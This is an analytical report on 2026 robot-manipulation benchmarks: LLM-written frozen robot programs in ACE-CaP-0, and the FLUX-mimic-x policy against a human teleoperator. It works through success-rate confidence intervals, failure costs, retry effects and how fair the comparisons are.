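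A harder test, Robots' Last Exam, opened to the public on November 28 with ten scenes from real workplaces, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation, as 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports.

### ACE-CaP-0: thinking before the task begins

A robot that repeats one job hundreds of times a day does not need a language model to work out the job each time. In *ACE-CaP-0* (Wei, Qing and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each task in advance, and the robot then ran the program without the model.

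During development, the model wrote a program, ran it on a robot with two arms and three cameras, checked the result and revised the code. It could ask for a demonstration, in which a person guided the arms through the task by hand rather than controlling them remotely, as in teleoperation. The model then received video, the path of the arms and the joint positions at important moments. It could also build a simulation to test an idea, such as whether a planned path would hit an obstacle. People could reset the scene for the model's trials at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations.

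The researchers then froze the program. A frozen program still uses the cameras and can move the arm differently in different scenes. If a charger lies ten centimetres to the left of its usual place, the program finds it in the image, calculates a new grasp position and sends the arm there. The rule for choosing a grasp stays the same, so the robot does not need to call the language model. The thinking time for each decision in the formula for task time therefore falls to the fraction of a second or so that ordinary software needs.

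Each program made 30 attempts. The last column of the table is calculated from the published success rates and times, assuming that the mean time covers all 30 attempts and that each attempt starts as soon as the previous one ends.

| Task | Successes | Mean time (minutes) | Throughput (tasks per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a parcel | 28 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Putting chicken pieces on a plate | 29 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
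| Putting flowers in a vase | 27 | 1.37 | 0.66 |
| Nesting cups | 28 | 1.58 | 0.59 |
| Plugging in a charger | 30 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| Packing bread | 25 | 1.93 | 0.43 |
| Uncapping a bottle | 27 | 2.23 | 0.40 |
| Packing shoes | 27 | 2.27 | 0.40 |

The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 attempts, or 92.1 percent. They were slow even with no language model to wait for. The robot needed more than a minute and a half to plug in a charger, which a person can do in a few seconds. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers, who can inspect the programs' logic, could make them more efficient but would then have to check that they still work.

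EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) points out that the researchers did not test a robot with the model active during the task, so their results cannot show that the fixed programs are faster. The net time saving is unknown because, although a robot that never calls the model doesn't have to wait for it, a live model might choose better movements or need fewer of them.

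The thinking still takes time, but it now happens before the robot runs the program. The charger program took 2.6 hours to develop, and the model generated 1.09 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. If a live model added two minutes of thinking to every insertion, the program would make up its development time after 78 insertions. A live model would be the better choice for a job that a robot does only once.

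Wei and colleagues also used the charger task to compare ways of developing a program. With written advice alone, the finished program succeeded in 60 percent of attempts. Videos of a person's hands raised this to 73 percent, and demonstrations with the robot's own arms raised it to 87 percent. When the model received all its advice and demonstrations at the start and could not ask for them as problems arose, development took almost twice as long and the program succeeded in only 53 percent of attempts.

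Simulation helped or hurt depending on how it was used. A model that could use simulation while working on the real robot produced the program that succeeded in all 30 attempts. A program refined entirely in simulation failed every time, before grasping the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real camera's blind spots at close range, so the program probably relied on information that the robot didn't have.

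These differences may be partly due to chance, because the researchers developed only one program under each condition. Thirty attempts give a fair estimate of how well a particular program works, but they cannot show whether the same method would produce an equally good program again. The researchers also did not test the programs under new conditions. A frozen program can recover only from mistakes that its rules anticipate, whereas a live model can look at an unfamiliar failure and try something else.

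### Comparing language models with policies and teleoperators

The ACE-CaP-0 programs' success rate is close to the teleoperator's 94.7 percent in the FLUX-mimic-x tests, and their best throughput is about a third of FLUX-mimic-x's 3.08 tasks per minute. Both sets of tests count successes on real robots and time the work, but those similarities alone don't justify a single ranking with FLUX-mimic-x first for speed and the teleoperator first for reliability.

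Such a ranking would mostly reflect the choice of tasks. In ACE-CaP-0, the same robot and method turned more than twice as many parcels per minute as they packed pairs of shoes. Packing a pair of shoes in a box counts as one task, although it requires at least two grasps and two placements. Counting each shoe as a task would double the throughput without changing what the robot did.

The robots differ too. The arm in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration costs about $150, and its motors and gripper would limit any controller, human or machine. The preparation also differs. In the BMW study, FLUX-mimic learned from hours of demonstrations of the same tasks. Artificial Analysis gave each language model five practice episodes, and Wei and colleagues let a model develop a separate program for every task. A manufacturer with a new product every week might prefer a slower language model that has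 had five practice episodes to a faster policy trained on eight hours of recordings.

Time limits alone can decide the outcome. A language model that took as long over each decision as in RoboColiseum could break the BMW study's 30-second rule before its first movement, even if it would eventually have placed the part perfectly. The same delay would not have affected its result in Berman and colleagues' simulations, because time stopped during each answer.

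## November 2026: FLUX-mimic-x against a human teleoperator

Far less is known about the FLUX-mimic-x tests than about mimic's study with BMW. The reported results are:

| | Successful tasks per minute | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX-mimic-x | 3.08 | 71.2% |
| Human teleoperator | 1.83 | 94.7% |

Web and news searches for the model's name and these four figures have not found the original test report. It may be somewhere that search engines cover poorly, such as a leaderboard or a video. The figures are best treated as provisional until readers can check them against the report.

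It is therefore unclear who ran the tests, who paid for them and whether mimic took part. No results for individual tasks have turned up, so the policy may have failed occasionally at every task or almost always with one difficult object. The teleoperator may also have been faster at some tasks. It is also unclear whether the tests included other models, such as Praxis-1.

These results are easy to confuse with two better-documented sets from the same month. MoveTheNeedle.news covered the BMW study of FLUX-mimic on November 19, and Runway published simulation results for Praxis-1 on November 11.

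### What is missing about the model and the tests

How FLUX-mimic-x differs from FLUX-mimic is unknown, so its speed is hard to explain. It could have a different video model, different training data or only different software for moving the arms. Other developers have made robots faster than their demonstrators by speeding up the recorded movements or by letting the robot practice, but there is no evidence on whether mimic did either.

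The missing details of the tests include the robot, the tasks and objects, the training data, the time limit and the rules for scoring attempts. The operator's experience and control device are also unknown, as is whether there was more than one operator.

The size of the policy's lead could also depend on whether the clock runs during resets. Suppose the policy takes 10 seconds per attempt and a person takes 20, with equal success rates. The policy then has twice the person's throughput. If the clock also runs while someone spends 10 seconds putting the parts back, the times become 20 and 30 seconds, and the policy's throughput is only one and a half times the person's.

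### How precise the success rates could be

Calculating a 95 percent confidence interval for a success rate requires the number of attempts, which is also missing. But the percentages rule out some numbers of attempts. A rate of 71.2 percent, for example, cannot come from 50 attempts, since 35 successes would be 70 percent and 36 would be 72.

The policy's 71.2 percent success rate requires at least 52 attempts, with 37 successes. The teleoperator's 94.7 percent requires at least 19, with 18 successes. If both made the same number of attempts, each made at least 132, with 94 successes for the policy and 125 for the teleoperator. These minimums assume that each rate is successes divided by attempts. They don't hold if the testers gave partial credit or averaged the rates of tasks that had different numbers of attempts.

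The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty. For a success rate p in n attempts, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. A simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit of 105 percent for 18 successes in 19 attempts, which is impossible. The Wilson limits always stay between 0 and 100 percent. The table shows them for the smallest possible numbers of attempts and for a larger test that would also produce the reported percentages.

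| Assumed number of attempts | FLUX-mimic-x | Teleoperator |
|---|---|---|
| 52 by the policy, 19 by the teleoperator | 58–82% | 75–99% |
| 132 by each | 63–78% | 89–97% |
| 528 by each | 67–75% | 92–96% |

The teleoperator was probably more reliable, even though the intervals in the first row overlap. If the two were equally reliable, the person would get a lead this large by chance only about three times in a hundred. With 132 attempts each, that probability would be negligible.

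These intervals treat every attempt as independent, which is rarely true of robot tests. If a policy cannot grasp a particular part, its attempts at that part will nearly all fail. More attempts at the same part then add little information about how the policy would do with others. A common correction is

effective attempts = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of attempts per object and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same object. Suppose that the policy made 132 attempts, 12 at each of 11 objects, and that ρ is 0.2. The test would then be worth only about 41 independent attempts, and the policy's interval would widen from 63–78 percent to about 56–83. The same problem affects the human figure if only one person operated the robot, because even thousands of attempts by one operator would not show how well another would do.

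### Whether the lead in speed could be luck

Luck affects both the number of successes and the time that attempts take. If attempt times do not depend on whether the attempt succeeds, the relative standard error of the throughput is approximately

√{[(1 − s)/s + v²] ÷ n},

where s is the success rate and v is the standard deviation of the attempt times divided by their average. The spread of times in the November tests is unknown. If v were 0.5, so that an attempt averaging 20 seconds typically varied by about 10 seconds either way, the 95 percent intervals would be:

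| Assumed number of attempts | FLUX-mimic-x, tasks per minute | Teleoperator, tasks per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 52 by the policy, 19 by the teleoperator | 2.4–3.8 | 1.4–2.3 |
| 132 by each | 2.7–3.5 | 1.7–2.0 |

Under these assumptions, the intervals do not overlap even with the fewest possible attempts, so the policy's lead in throughput is unlikely to be luck. The policy's interval would be wider if its failures usually took longer than its successes, because an unlucky run would then lose time as well as completed tasks.

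## What the lead in speed is worth when more attempts fail

Dividing a throughput by a success rate gives the number of attempts per minute, provided that the throughput counts all the time spent on attempts, including the failed ones. On that assumption, FLUX-mimic-x made 3.08 ÷ 0.712 = 4.33 attempts a minute. The other rates follow in the same way:

| | FLUX-mimic-x | Teleoperator |
|---|---|---|
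| Attempts per minute | 4.33 | 1.93 |
| Average seconds per attempt | 13.9 | 31.0 |
| Successes per minute | 3.08 | 1.83 |
| Failures per minute | 1.25 | 0.10 |

The policy completes 68 percent more tasks per minute than the teleoperator, but it also fails about 12 times as often per minute. To complete 1,000 tasks, the policy would need 5.4 hours and fail about 404 times, while the teleoperator would need 9.1 hours and fail 56 times. The policy would therefore save 3.7 hours but fail roughly 350 more times.

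### Break-even points

If failures cost only time, the policy stays ahead until the extra failures use up the 3.7 hours, which works out at about 38 seconds each. More generally, if an attempt takes t seconds on average, a share s of attempts succeed, and someone needs r seconds to clear up after each failure, then

seconds per success = [t + (1 − s) × r] ÷ s.

The policy and the teleoperator each complete 1.72 tasks a minute when r, the time it takes to clear up after a failure, is 38.2 seconds. If clearing up takes 10 seconds, the policy completes 2.55 tasks a minute and the teleoperator 1.80. If every failure jams the fixture for a minute, the policy completes 1.37 and the teleoperator 1.66.

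Failures can also damage parts or cause trouble later. Let c be the cost of a failure, measured in successes, so that c = 2 means that one failure cancels the value of two completed tasks. Then

net output per minute = successes per minute − c × failures per minute.

The policy and the teleoperator are level when

c = (3.08 − 1.83) ÷ (1.25 − 0.10) = 1.09.

If a failure costs more than about 1.09 successes, the teleoperator does more useful work. At a higher cost, the policy would need a better success rate to keep up, even if it went on making 4.33 attempts a minute:

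| Cost of a failure, in successes | Success rate the policy needs to match the teleoperator |
|---|---|
| 1.09 | 71.2% |
| 2.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 97% |

These comparisons leave out wages. A teleoperator can steer only one robot at a time, but a person who only clears failures can look after several. If each failure takes 20 seconds to clear, FLUX-mimic-x needs help 29 percent of the time, so one person could in principle tend three robots. The three robots would complete about 6.5 tasks a minute, three and a half times as many as that person could complete by teleoperation. The real figure would be somewhat lower because two robots would sometimes need help at once.

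A slow robot can still be useful if nobody has to stand beside it to help. In *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, 董 reported from a robotics forum in Shanghai in July 2026 that a Dyna Robotics robot had folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, a rate of only about one napkin every 1.8 minutes.

### How the testers' method would change the result

The 38 seconds and the 1.09 successes hold only if the testers calculated throughput in the way assumed here. If they timed only successful attempts, 3.08 tasks a minute means that a success took 19.5 seconds, and the figure leaves out the time lost to failures. If failures took as long as successes, the true throughputs would then be 2.19 tasks a minute for the policy and 1.73 for the teleoperator, a lead of 27 percent instead of 68. The policy would fall behind once each failure cancelled out 0.58 successes or took 21 seconds to clear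 up.

The testers may instead have included the time for resetting the scene. If resetting took 5 seconds of every attempt, and a factory had a conveyor to do it, the policy would complete 4.82 tasks a minute there and the teleoperator 2.18. The policy's lead would grow to 121 percent. If the published figures already include some time for clearing up failures, the 38-second limit would apply only to delays beyond that time.

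Averaging speed and success rate over tasks can give the wrong number of failures per minute. Chisari and colleagues reported that FLUX-mimic's success rates in the BMW study ranged from 61.1 to 100 percent on one robot, and FLUX-mimic-x may have been just as uneven. Suppose that the tests had two tasks and that the policy completed 5 a minute with 95 percent success on one, and 1.16 a minute with 47.4 percent success on the other. The averages are exactly 3.08 a minute and 71.2 percent. But with equal time on each task, the policy would fail 0.78 times a minute, not the 1.25 calculated from the averages, and the break-even point would rise to 1.86 successes per failure. If the success rates were swapped, the averages would be the same, but the policy would fail 2.80 times a minute and the break-even point would drop to 0.46. Both calculations keep the teleoperator's figures unchanged.

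Arkhangelskiy avoids some of this ambiguity by comparing the policy and the teleoperator on each object and then averaging the ratios. Arkhangelskiy still warns that production throughput also depends on resets, recoveries and interventions that the score leaves out.

### Second and third attempts

A failed attempt matters less if the robot can simply try again. If every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, then

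success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

FLUX-mimic-x succeeds 71.2 percent of the time on the first attempt, 91.7 percent within two attempts and 97.6 percent within three. Most jobs need only one attempt, so the average time rises only to about 18 seconds with up to two attempts and 19 seconds with up to three. Two full attempts take about 28 seconds, less than the teleoperator needs for one, and the policy's success rate within two attempts is close to the teleoperator's 94.7 percent on a single attempt.

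Retrying reduces the number of parts left unfinished from 288 in a thousand to 24 with up to three attempts, but throughput stays at 3.08 tasks a minute because every attempt takes time. With retries, the teleoperator would reach 99.7 percent success within two attempts, at an average of about 33 seconds.

More attempts don't help if a policy fails in the same way every time. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, a July 2026 study of assembly work, describes a learned policy that failed when someone removed a red plastic block from the background, because the block had been there during training. The policy also failed when a cable that had been tied along the robot's arm was loosened. The team solved these problems by cropping the camera images to the work area and using pulleys to hold the cables in place.

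Suppose that FLUX-mimic-x could never handle 20 percent of the parts but succeeded with the rest 89 percent of the time. It would still succeed on 71.2 percent of first attempts, but allowing three attempts per part would raise its overall success rate only to 79.9 percent. Throughput would fall to 2.31 tasks a minute, because the robot would try each impossible part three times. Such a robot should set a part aside after one or two failures.

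The published failures may well be of this persistent kind. If an attempt ran until a time limit, the robot could already have corrected its easier mistakes, and the remaining failures would be those it could not correct.

Retrying also requires someone or something to notice the failure. Suppose a camera check misses one failure in ten and the robot stops as soon as the check passes. With up to three attempts per part, about 3.8 percent of parts would leave the station faulty. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), Siemens describes a job where this could easily happen. The robot has to tuck a transparent bag of accessories into a cardboard package so that nothing sticks up above the closing level. A slightly raised corner of clear plastic is hard to see and would cause trouble only when the package closes.

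Some failures rule out a second attempt. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes failures of deployed robots as costly, hard to diagnose and often irreversible. A bent connector pin is an example of all three, since the robot can't straighten it and a camera may not show it.

### Sorting loose items

Sorting is close to the ideal case for a fast robot with a modest success rate. If the gripper misses an item, it usually stays in the bin, and the robot loses only the time spent on that attempt. The throughput already includes this time, so the policy keeps its whole lead.

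Manufacturers seem to accept many failures per minute in this kind of work if the failures are harmless. *Inbolt Releases Physical AI Bin Picking System* (Automation World, 2026) gives Inbolt's own figures for a system that takes less than a second per pick in live production and succeeds up to 95 percent of the time. At one pick a second, a 5 percent failure rate means three failures a minute, more than twice as many as FLUX-mimic-x had.

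Some sorting failures cause further problems. A person has to pick up an item that falls on the floor, and an item in the wrong tray may reach a customer. If each wrongly sorted item cancels out five successes and other failures carry no extra penalty, the policy loses its advantage once about 22 percent of failures are wrongly sorted items. The split between types of failure therefore matters as much as the overall success rate. Arkhangelskiy's bin-picking tests record this split. They class safety stops and items lost outside the workspace as unrecoverable, and attempts that ran out of time as only slow.

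On many lines, the robot also has to keep pace with a conveyor. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a simulated benchmark of factory work, uses intervals of 4, 5 and 6 seconds between products. An interval of 6 seconds brings 600 products an hour. At its speed in the November tests, FLUX-mimic-x would need three robots to attempt them all, and at a success rate of 71.2 percent they would complete 427. Six teleoperators would complete 568. A conveyor also carries away the items a robot misses, so the robot can't try again unless the line brings them back.

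Extra speed is worth less on a slower line. If parts arrive every 31 seconds and each allows only one attempt, both the policy and the teleoperator can keep up, and the teleoperator completes more parts because more of their attempts succeed. The policy benefits from its speed only if it can use the spare 17 seconds to try again.

### Inserting a costly part

Suppose each completed insertion earns a factory €2 and one failure in 20 destroys a part worth €100. The average failure then costs €5, or the earnings from 2.5 successes, which is well above the break-even point. Per minute, FLUX-mimic-x would earn €6.16 from its successes and lose €6.23 through its failures. The teleoperator would earn €3.66 and lose 51 cents, for a net gain of €3.15. FLUX-mimic-x could match that only if no more than about one in 41 of its failures destroyed the part.

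Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told the Shanghai forum that one failure can mean losing components or even a whole machine, 董 reports. Dyna's chief scientist, Yecheng Ma, said that a robot with a low success rate has little commercial value. AgiBot claims a success rate of 99.99 percent over nearly 65,000 operations on an electronics production line, which means about six or seven failures. A success rate of 71.2 percent would have meant about 18,700 failures.

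The closest published comparison for an insertion task comes from the Canadian company Sanctuary AI. The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI validates physical AI performance at Tier 1 automotive supplier* (2026) gives a success rate above 99.5 percent and a cycle time of 2.54 seconds for plugging flexible wires into targets on a moving conveyor. Sanctuary says this matched the speed of the customer's production line and met the industrial benchmark for performance.

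The trial was fairly small. Humanoid.guide's *Sanctuary AI deploys its Physical AI on industrial robots* reports 313 insertions in 40 minutes, so a success rate above 99.5 percent allows at most one failure. With one failure, the true rate could plausibly be from 98.2 to 99.9 percent. Insertions also averaged 7.7 seconds over the whole trial, three times the stated cycle time. Pauses between insertions could explain the difference, but they would also reduce a factory's output.

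Other jobs allow more time. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, gives cycle times of about 9 to 10 seconds for robots that assemble micro-motors. FLUX-mimic-x takes 13.9 seconds per attempt, which is not far from that, but 19.5 seconds per success. Its tasks may have been longer or shorter than assembling a small motor, so the comparison shows only that its speed is of the right order of magnitude.

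There is no general standard for how reliable a factory robot must be, and the survey found no peer-reviewed study of the economics of dexterous robots. It proposes targets for a robot in a commercial kitchen: a success rate above 95 percent, at most about one human takeover per hour, and cycle times no more than 1.2 to 1.5 times those of a skilled worker. Even the teleoperator in the November tests would narrowly miss the target for success rate.

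FLUX-mimic-x fails about 75 times an hour and the teleoperator about 6 times. If every failure needed a person to take over, a policy making 4.33 attempts a minute would have to succeed in 99.6 percent of them to meet a limit of one takeover an hour. A faster robot needs a higher success rate to meet the same limit because it makes more attempts each hour.

### The teleoperator as a standard of comparison

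The kitchen targets compare the robot with a skilled worker, who is usually much faster than a teleoperator. The launch announcement for PhAIL, the benchmark behind Arkhangelskiy's study, gives results for people who moved the same items by hand and through the robot. In a presentation on robots with touch sensors, Fishel (2023) reports two standard tests of dexterity. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) measured how people moved an eye-surgery instrument after some practice.

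| Task | By hand | By teleoperation | Advantage of working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving items between bins (PhAIL) | 1,331 an hour | 330 an hour | 4.0 times as fast |
| Moving blocks (Fishel) | 87.3 a minute | 19.0 a minute | 4.6 times |
| Setting a table (Fishel) | 10.75 s | 129.87 s | 12.1 times |
| Moving an eye-surgery instrument | 37.2 s | 111.0 s | 3.0 times |

FLUX-mimic-x completed 1.68 times as many tasks per minute as the teleoperator. It would also beat a person working by hand only if manual work were less than 1.68 times as productive as teleoperation, and none of these studies found a gap that small. With the fourfold gap from PhAIL, a person working by hand would complete about 7.4 tasks a minute, more than twice as many as FLUX-mimic-x.

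The eye-surgery study also suggests why teleoperators are slow. They moved the instrument along a shorter path than people did by hand, but at about a quarter of the speed and in 3.5 times as many separate movements. With practice, the gap in completion time shrank by about 27 seconds per trial. A policy could outpace such an operator just by moving faster and skipping the stops, without choosing better movements, though an experienced teleoperator would be harder to beat.

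Touch feedback improves reliability more consistently than it improves speed. In *ViHaTeleop* (2026), nine people teleoperated a robot with and without vibrations that signaled contact. The vibrations raised the success rate on all six tasks, by 2.2 to 15.6 percentage points. With them, inserting a peg took 12 percent less time, but a handover from one hand to the other took 40 percent longer. Better touch feedback might therefore have brought the November teleoperator closer to a 100 percent success rate without reducing the policy's lead in speed.

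The control device can matter as much as the operator. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares four teleoperation systems. Scooping salt took 37 seconds with the best one, which was designed to help operators avoid failures, and 67 seconds with virtual-reality controls. That 1.8-fold difference is slightly larger than the policy's lead in the November tests. The times cover only successful attempts, but the virtual-reality system was also the slowest at folding towels and handing over a cup. *GELLO* (2023), which introduced a low-cost leader arm, found that a better device can raise both speed and success rates. If the teleoperator in November had a poor device, they might have overtaken the policy with a good one.

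*The Helping Hand* (2018) reported a pattern strikingly like that of the November tests, years before today's robot models existed. Users of an assistive robot arm could steer its gripper step by step or choose an action and let software carry it out. The automated arm was five times as fast but succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent under manual control. Software can be faster than a person whose controls are slow, even if the software is not especially skillful.

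The best argument for using the teleoperator as a standard is still that a slow arm or a clumsy gripper limits the person and the policy alike, so the comparison mostly tests how well each controls the robot. If both used the same robot, the teleoperator's 94.7 percent also shows that the robot could do nearly every task. Most of the policy's failures must then come from its control, so it needs better control before better hardware.

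But the policy's lead in speed comes partly from good control and partly from not having to work through a teleoperation device. The policy sends its commands straight to the robot, while the person's pass through a device that adds delay, removes most of the sense of touch and may translate movements badly. The device is a handicap on most tasks, though it occasionally helps. In *Telemanipulation with Chopsticks* (2020), people succeeded more often at some tasks when a robot held the chopsticks, and 15 of 25 said it made grasping simpler, for instance because it kept a steady grip.

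The relevant comparison depends on what the robot would replace. In a contaminated building or on the seabed, the alternative to a policy may be a teleoperator, and the November figures then apply directly. In a factory where people assemble parts by hand, a manufacturer needs a test like the one in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), which timed a robot against three experienced workers on a working electric-motor line. The test also distinguished the robot's nominal cycle time from its effective pace, which includes pauses for safety and for moving materials.

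By this standard, whether the robots save labor depends on how long failures take to clear up. If each failure took 20 seconds, one person tending three FLUX-mimic-x robots would oversee about 6.5 completed tasks a minute. With PhAIL's fourfold gap, the same person would complete 7.4 a minute by hand, with no robots to buy. If each failure took only 10 seconds, one person could tend five robots, which together would complete more tasks than the person would by hand.
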